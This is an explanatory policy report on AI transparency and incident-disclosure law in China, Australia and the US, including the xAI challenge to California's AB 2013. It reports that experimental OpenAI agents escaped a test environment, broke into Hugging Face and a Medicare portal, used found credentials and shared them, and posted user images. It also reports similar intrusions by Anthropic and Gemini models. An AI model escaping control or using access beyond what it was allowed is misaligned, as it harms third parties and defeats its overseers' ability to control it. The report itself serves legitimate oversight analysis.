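China's rules on humanlike AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, require companies to tell the state much more. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025 that covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video.

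Under the draft, a provider had to assess the safety of its service and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launched or significantly changed a humanlike feature, and when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covered users' ages, how long they spent on the service, how the provider identified people at risk and responded to emergencies, and how it handled complaints. A provider also had to file information about its algorithms with the regulator, and app stores had to check that it had completed its assessments and filings. The final rules kept the system of assessments and filings.

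Much of this resembles what the FTC demanded from the seven companies, but the FTC has to decide to ask for it. The Chinese regulator receives reports routinely, starting when a service launches, so it doesn't need a leak to know where to look. If an American agency had held a file like this on Meta, it might have questioned the rules about children before a reporter did.

Chinese users learn far less than their government does. The draft required providers to tell people they were talking to a machine and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. China's existing algorithm registry publishes short descriptions of the systems companies have filed, but not the full assessments behind them. A parent could confirm that a companion app was registered, but not find out how often it had failed to detect a child in distress.

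The regulator also has purposes besides safety. The draft prohibited content that encourages suicide, endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the same assessment that protects vulnerable users can help the state control what chatbots say about politics. Users cannot independently check which kind of content the regulator examines most closely. If it decides that a popular service is safe enough, or overlooks a problem for its own reasons, journalists and courts in China have much less freedom to challenge the decision than those in the United States.

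## OpenAI's unreleased agents: what outsiders learned in 2026, and when

Under the Chinese rules, a company starts reporting when it launches a service. But an AI developer can use a model internally for months without launching anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for its own research broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then searched its records and found that its agents had also entered or misused other organisations' websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

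### Models that only their developer uses

Internal deployment means using an AI system only inside the company that built it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) contrast it with public release, which lets outsiders learn about a model through customer complaints, researchers' tests, news articles and competitors' interest. An internal model attracts none of this attention, and regulators may not know it exists. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators need information to oversee these models and only oversight could compel companies to provide it. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let regulators request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

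A release date also gives a regulator an obvious moment to ask for a safety assessment. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems every week, so a model assessed in January may be rather different by March.

Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Companies train their public chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but their researchers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The users are employees rather than strangers, and refusals would get in the way of research. Some internal models can also edit experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Outsiders who test the public chatbot therefore learn little about the version the company's staff use.

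In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this problem to grow. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner can use it to build a better model, and may gain more by keeping it from competitors than by selling access to it. They recommended that companies tell selected officials about a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. In return, a government might offer help with energy supplies and security. But they addressed these recommendations to the companies, and those with something to hide are the least likely to follow them voluntarily.

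Governments supervise other dangerous industries more closely. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a new medicine. An AI company might object that most of its experiments are harmless and that it runs too many for anyone to review in advance. That is a good argument against requiring approval for each experiment, but it gives the company little reason to withhold from a regulator which advanced models exist and what they can reach on the internet.

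The definition of internal deployment could create a loophole. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when a company is still building a system and has not put it to work. OpenAI says that its agents misbehaved during training and evaluation, which looks more like development. A law that required reports only about deployed models, including those deployed only internally, might therefore have missed all of OpenAI's incidents.

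### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were the likely source. In late July, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, according to the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz (*OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*).

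OpenAI published a full report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that it had given access, published their findings the same day. While trying to do well on a test, agents had got onto the internet, shared login details with one another and reached private data on Hugging Face's servers. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for research, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*.

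Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the records that explained why. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but over the summer it concluded that the models had resorted to unapproved methods to solve hard tasks, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. If the model's behaviour is the problem, the company has to fix the vulnerability and also check whether the same thing happened in earlier training runs, where nobody was looking for it.

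### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Australian incidents during such a check. In June it had been training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to OpenAI's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics. When it had difficulty finding them, it got into a non-public part of the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a federal agency, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

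OpenAI sent its notice 83 days after the access, whether both dates are given in US or Australian time. Most accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), date the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September. That makes 84 days, but the first is a US date and the second an Australian one. The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on them, puts the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, which was 9 September in the United States.

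According to the same timeline, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

OpenAI sent the notice to an email address for security tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's security team had reported a "security vulnerability" in the portal, much as an independent researcher would report a bug. The email did say that an OpenAI model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, but someone skimming the inbox could have missed that the sender's own software had broken in. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after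 the email.

The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials, which are passwords, keys and other login details. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but at the end of September it listed credentials in its public statement among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have discovered this later, or used the word in two senses. If neither is true, the agency believed during its first days on the case that its login details were safe when they were not.

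Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*), about two weeks after OpenAI's email. The government had also kept the breach secret for a few days because it needed time to secure the portal, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September.

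In that statement OpenAI also described milder incidents on the websites of two state bodies and a national health statistics institute. OpenAI's agents failed to get past the institute's access controls, for example, and appear to have downloaded only public material from it.

### American government websites

On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had affected dozens of other organisations. Some agents had bypassed access controls or used login details they found exposed online. Others had posted information on public websites, including wiki pages that they used as message boards. OpenAI said it would generally withhold organisations' names where it needed to protect them, and let each one decide whether to come forward. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations.

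That policy is reasonable for a small company whose website is still vulnerable, but less convincing for a government department, because citizens have an interest in knowing that someone else's software has been in its systems. Reporters soon named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) covered the story on 26 September.

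Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, identified OpenAI agents that had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights pages, according to Perspectives Med's *Contrôle de l’IA*, which draws on the New York Times. Agents had also used login details found online to extract data from the Census Bureau's website. OpenAI said that the agents had obtained only public information from the federal sites and that no data breach had occurred, but acknowledged that the behaviour was worrying.

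Transluce also found unusual activity on the websites of several states, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. Agents leave traces on the websites they visit, so outsiders can sometimes detect unreleased models. But the traces don't always show whose agent it was or what its task was.

In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI had separated the images from their accounts. The company did not answer the news agency AFP's question about whether the images showed recognisable people, so anyone who uploaded a family photograph cannot tell whether it was among them.

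### The incidents compared

On 30 July Anthropic also reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into several systems during a test in May. Gemini did so by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

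| Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Date unknown; Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face; late July by OpenAI; full report 26 August |
| OpenAI model enters Medicare portal, 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September (9 September in the US) | By 24 September, by the prime minister; 28 September by OpenAI |
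| OpenAI agents misuse US government websites, dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Late September, by OpenAI and the press |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaks into several systems, May | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Too many cells are unknown to say which company warned its victims fastest. OpenAI's record on the Medicare portal looks the worst partly because a parliament published the correspondence. Anthropic may have warned the three organisations within a day of discovering the breaches or waited for weeks.

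OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for coming forward. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was voluntary at the time, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard as *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

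### Why the notices came late

OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for most of the summer, which accounts for up to 54 of the 83 days. Its security team found the incident only by going back through billions of training and evaluation runs. By the autumn, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on that review and using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The review was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records. Not knowing is a believable excuse, but it reflects badly on how OpenAI monitored its agents in June. The company says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once.

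Kwon said that OpenAI waited the remaining 29 days because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to anyone. It is fair for companies to investigate first, since a false alarm wastes the victim's time, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later, as carmakers can with crash reports. If the email was wrong about the credentials, the notice was not very accurate even after the extra month. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

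Security can justify keeping a breach from the public until the victim has repaired the system, but it is a poor reason not to tell the victim. Services Australia could not repair a vulnerability it did not know about. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that AI had cut the usual time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If his figure is roughly right, other hackers had ample time to exploit the same vulnerability during those 29 days.

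OpenAI also had reasons to worry about its reputation. It was helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney and wanted Australia to relax its copyright law for AI training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in September, about a week before the government received formal notice. No published document shows that Altman knew about the breach at the time or that anyone delayed the email to protect the company's image. OpenAI may have used a public inbox, even though its executives were already meeting ministers, because it wanted little attention. It is just as possible that a security team followed its usual procedure for reporting bugs and never told the people who dealt with governments. OpenAI's internal messages from August and early September would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

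Altman conceded in late September that OpenAI had reviewed and disclosed the incidents more slowly than he would have liked. The review covers activity back to November 2025, and the company expects it to take months, so the list of incidents may grow.

### What the Australian inquiries obtained

The Albanese government announced a rapid review on 24 September. Under its *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the review would examine how AI companies should report incidents, how agencies share information and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate. Services Australia and the national cybersecurity coordinator took part, so some officials who had handled the incident also helped to review it.

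Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in public on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon. OpenAI apologised, explained the delay and said it knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had found no similar cases in Australia. The committee could not check either statement at the hearing because the records are on the companies' own servers.

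The documents tabled in November have been more revealing. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. They come from the government's files, so they include what OpenAI told officials but not its internal discussions.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the findings or the report, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public can't see what the review concluded about the 29 days or the government's slow response. Some of the report may describe weaknesses in government systems that hackers could use, but the government could have removed those passages and published the rest.

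Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the actual recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that can fine companies and test their models. It will also consider requiring companies to manage safety throughout a model's development, admit independent evaluators and publish their safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. A rule that applied throughout development would cover experimental models like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

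Companies that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties. This may help victims, because a company that expects a large fine for reporting what it finds has a reason not to search its logs carefully. The protection should not cover companies that knew and waited, or they would have little reason to meet the deadline.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the model broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. A court might have found an offence if someone had brought a case. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would not require prosecutors to show that a person intended the break-in.

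### The American inquiries

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers more broadly, as an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. It is unclear what either inquiry had obtained by December. The FTC normally keeps ongoing investigations confidential, so it may already have records that no other outsider has seen.

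Some senators want companies to disclose more without an investigation. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, their measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had written to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, together with organisations such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They complained that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", and asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' voluntary promises of openness but noted that these reach only as far as the companies allow. (Whether state law already required OpenAI to report any of the incidents is a separate question.)

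### Disclosing how AI builds AI

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), the plan would give the federal government a closer look at this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

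Kwon and Casper make a strong argument for such a rule. They point out that a company's internal models affect which public models it builds next and how soon, so decisions that no outsider can examine eventually affect everyone who uses its products. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from executives' remarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and Altman has set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A regulator can't learn from either remark which models are doing the work, what they have permission to change or who checks the results.

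Companies will reasonably object that their research methods are among their most valuable secrets. A rival could learn a great deal from a detailed account of how a model designs experiments, but would learn much less from a list of the models in use, the systems they can reach and the number of times staff had to stop them.

The numbers would need careful definitions. Two companies could both report that AI wrote 90% of their code, even if only one had engineers check every line. A rule limited to AI research would also not have covered the Medicare breach, because the model was looking up spending on skin medicines as part of its own training. Officials would have needed an incident report to learn of the breach.

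## State disclosure laws and xAI's challenge to California

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law, SB 53, that required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the state. Another California law, AB 2013, required developers to publish a summary of their training data. AB 2013 gives everyone the same small amount of information and makes no exception for trade secrets, while SB 53 lets companies black out parts of the documents they publish and send the most sensitive information to the state in confidence. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, is challenging AB 2013 in court, and its case could affect how much states can make AI companies tell the public.

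### AB 2013: a summary of the training data

AB 2013 applies to companies of any size that build a generative AI system, or materially change someone else's, and offer it to the Californian public. It applies to companion chatbots too. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national defence.

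A company must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. Mondaq lists the 12 categories the summary must cover. The company must name the datasets' sources or owners, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, estimate the number of data points and describe their types. It must say whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether it bought or licensed any of the datasets. It must also describe any cleaning or processing, say when the data were collected and first used, and disclose any use of synthetic (computer-generated) data.

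The statute doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries that cover all 12 categories without naming a single dataset. They list general types of data, such as public information, material from business partners, data from users and synthetic data. OpenAI says its data include material that "may be protected by copyright", an issue that lawsuits against the company had already raised. Anthropic adds that it collects public web pages with a crawler, a program that visits sites automatically.

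*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from one of her drawings. She might learn from a summary which source to check and when the company collected the data. But the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may never get an answer.

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the attorney general can enforce it under California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that posts a vague summary therefore runs little risk until the attorney general decides to bring a case.

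### SB 53: what companies publish and what they tell the state

SB 53 covers far fewer companies. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most makers of humanoid robots and companion apps probably fall outside the law, even if their products are dangerous.

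Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Each developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

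A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It does not have to publish one for a model that it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies "another reasonable schedule", so the company can largely set the timetable.

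Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete text for five years. The attorney general could use that text in a later case to check whether the redacted information was really a trade secret. But SB 53 does not require companies to send the complete text to anyone or to have redactions approved in advance, so a company may hold the only copy. By contrast, a federal agency that withholds a record under Exemption 4 has the record itself.

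One useful limit on this freedom is that a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore redact a worrying test result where the law allows it, but can't claim the test went well.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

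The public cannot read the incident reports or the summaries about internal use, which are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

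The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model, whether or not it has released the model. Outsiders can't confirm how much computing power went into the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. It probably passed the threshold for a frontier model if it was built on one of the company's large models, since the original training counts towards the total.

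The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The agents did reach private data on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face hosts other developers' models. Even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, though, nobody has reported an injury. (A separate definition, in the Act's chapter on whistleblowers, also counts damage to property.)

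The second is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct resembles two of the behaviours in the definition, an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control. But on the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when more than 50 people have been killed or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. The Act counts damage to intangible property, which might include data, but not a fall in a company's share value. No published account puts Hugging Face's losses anywhere near $1 billion.

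The attorney general could argue for a broader reading, under which smaller harm would be enough if the same conduct might foreseeably have led to a catastrophe. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally, and the legislature said it wanted the state to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the legislature also chose very high thresholds, which would have little effect if a moderately harmful hack could count.

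The third kind is loss of control of a frontier model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, as far as is publicly known.

The fourth kind, which requires no injury or damage, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

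OpenAI's agents certainly defeated a control when they got out of a closed test environment. It is less clear whether they used deception, because agents can break through a barrier without deceiving the person who built it. The case for a report would be strong if the agents disguised their network traffic from OpenAI or wrote false accounts of what they were doing. If they only found a weakness and used it, OpenAI could reasonably say that nobody was deceived. The evidence is in the agents' logs and written reasoning, and the public has seen only part of each.

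OpenAI would not be exempt from the duty just because the agents were taking a test. The exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one measured how well a model performs a hard task. The remaining question is whether the incident showed increased catastrophic risk. A group of agents escaping and breaking into another company looks like good evidence of it, though OpenAI might answer that the damage was limited and that its public models have stronger safeguards.

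On the public facts, the first three definitions probably do not apply, but the fourth might. If it does, and the 15-day period began on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source of the attack, the report was due by 4 August. OpenAI could argue for a later date because it first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and the period starts with the discovery of a *critical safety incident*, not a break-in. Its public announcement in late July would not have replaced a report to the state.

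A public records request can't reveal whether OpenAI filed one. The company or a legislator who received a copy could say so, but the state's annual report will give only anonymous totals.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require much more.

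The complaint, summarised by Mondaq, makes three claims under the US Constitution. The first is that California is taking xAI's property without paying for it. Developers spend heavily to find good data that their competitors are not using, and xAI says a rival could benefit from knowing what types of data it chose, how much of each it used and for what purpose. xAI complained in its request for an injunction that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

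The second claim is that the law compels xAI to speak, and the First Amendment restricts compelled speech much as it restricts censorship. The third is that the law is too vague to obey, because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and gives no guidance on how much a summary should contain.

The vagueness claim makes the property claim harder to win. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, xAI can hardly show that it must reveal its secrets to comply. The two other big developers had also complied without revealing much, so xAI needed to explain why a similarly detailed summary would hurt it more than them.

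California replied that xAI had no standing to sue because the state had not threatened to enforce the law against it. The state also argued that the law regulates commercial speech, which has weaker protection than political or artistic speech, and that the summaries help consumers choose between products.

### The ruling of March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), though other accounts give 5 March. xAI had to show that it was likely to win to get a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued. Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown this.

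xAI did win on standing. It plainly did not want to publish more than it already had, and California would not promise to leave it alone, so it faced a credible risk of enforcement.

On the property claim, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The more precisely xAI describes a secret in its court papers, the more it gives away. The standard solution is for courts to let a company file the details under seal, where only the judge and the other side can read them.

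The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they might use. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He doubted that a summary of training data would be useless to every consumer, but said there was still little evidence on whether the law goes further than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough.

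He found the vagueness claim premature, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble.

xAI appealed. Its brief of May 2026 called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate reporting. As of 28 November they had not published a decision, so California could still enforce the law. Even a victory on appeal might only give xAI its temporary injunction, with the rest of the case still to come.

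### Pesticides, cigarettes and the taking of trade secrets

The leading case on whether disclosure can amount to a taking is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit health and safety data that had cost millions of dollars to produce. Congress then allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' products.

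The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that the outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from publishing the marked data. Monsanto had a right to rely on that promise, so publishing data it submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation.

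No such promise existed before 1972, and after 1978 the law gave companies notice that the agency might publish their data, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected secrecy in either period. A company that submits data in return for permission to sell has made a bargain, provided it knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate public purpose.

The Court said in a footnote that a company may have a claim if publication helps its competitors. But if customers stop buying a pesticide because publication reveals its harmful side effects, the government has not taken a trade secret. On this reasoning, xAI could not claim compensation for users who left Grok after reading about its training data and disliking what they learned, nor could a robot maker claim it for orders lost after buyers learned how hard its robot's arm hits.

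Philip Morris v. Reilly is more helpful to xAI. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each cigarette brand's additives, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it decided that doing so could reduce health risks. In 2002 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck down these provisions as an uncompensated taking.

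The lead opinion reasoned that publishing the recipes would destroy most of their value, because competitors could use them to copy a brand. Massachusetts had offered little evidence that the lists would make anyone healthier. The opinion also concluded that the right to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts, unlike a pesticide registration, was not a benefit the state could offer in return for the companies' secrets.

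California doesn't register chatbots either, so xAI can borrow that last argument. But a statement that a chatbot learned from public websites and licensed data reveals much less than a list of additives by brand and quantity, which is close to a recipe. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company that has invented a better way to filter data. AB 2013 requires the company to say that it filters the data, which it can do without revealing how. If California demanded summaries detailed enough to reveal the method, Reilly would help xAI much more, though a First Circuit decision does not bind courts in California.

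Judges usually decide such cases by weighing three factors from Penn Central, a 1978 Supreme Court case. They consider the economic damage to the owner, the character of the government's action and whether the owner reasonably expected, when it invested, that the government would not interfere. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do xAI much damage. He also argues that nobody who invested in AI training data a few years ago could have counted on the industry staying unregulated.

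The law's reach back to 2022 weakens his second argument. A company that released a chatbot in early 2024 could not have weighed the disclosure duty beforehand, and it can't undo the release now. xAI began work in 2023 and the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, so some of xAI's data choices predate the law. A court troubled by this might protect xAI's older models and leave the duty in place for new ones.

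The Ninth Circuit has already rejected a similar claim from drug makers. An Oregon law requires them to report pricing information for certain drugs to the state. The state publishes this information, but it may publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. In PhRMA v. Stolfi, the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the law that August, with one of the three judges partly dissenting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the drug makers' trade association complains that the court ruled out their claim because they had chosen to work in a highly regulated industry.

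If that is a fair description, Stolfi helps California less than it seems to, because governments have regulated drugs for a century and had hardly begun to regulate AI when xAI started. Oregon also had not published any trade secrets, according to Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, so the court was judging the law in general rather than a particular company's loss. The Supreme Court may still hear Stolfi. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

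### Compelled speech and the danger to SB 53

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) on its speech claim could threaten other laws such as SB 53, while a ruling on property or vagueness would probably affect little beyond AB 2013.

Much depends on how strictly judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which a state must prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it. Bernal applied the intermediate test. California's supporters want a more lenient standard still, named after the 1985 case Zauderer, which permits the government to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product as long as they are not unjustified or unduly burdensome. (PPC Land wrongly describes Zauderer as the stricter test and says that xAI asked for it.)

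Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief in support of California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. It notes that the law does not require a company to hand over its datasets, source code or algorithms. The comparison suits the legal test, since a label consists of plain facts about a product. But the summaries published so far are less informative than an ingredient label should be, closer to a food label that lists only "plants, animals and some synthetic ingredients".

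Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided US Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, a case about two California climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because these concern other people's conduct and a company may have to rely on estimates. It also blocked all of the second law, SB 261, which requires companies to report publicly on their climate-related financial risks.

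AB 2013 is fairly safe from legal challenge after this ruling, because the data a company used is a fact about its own operations, much like its emissions. The copyright disclosure is slightly more open to challenge, because a company that has copied billions of web pages may not know who owns them all. However, the company can say so in a sentence, as OpenAI did.

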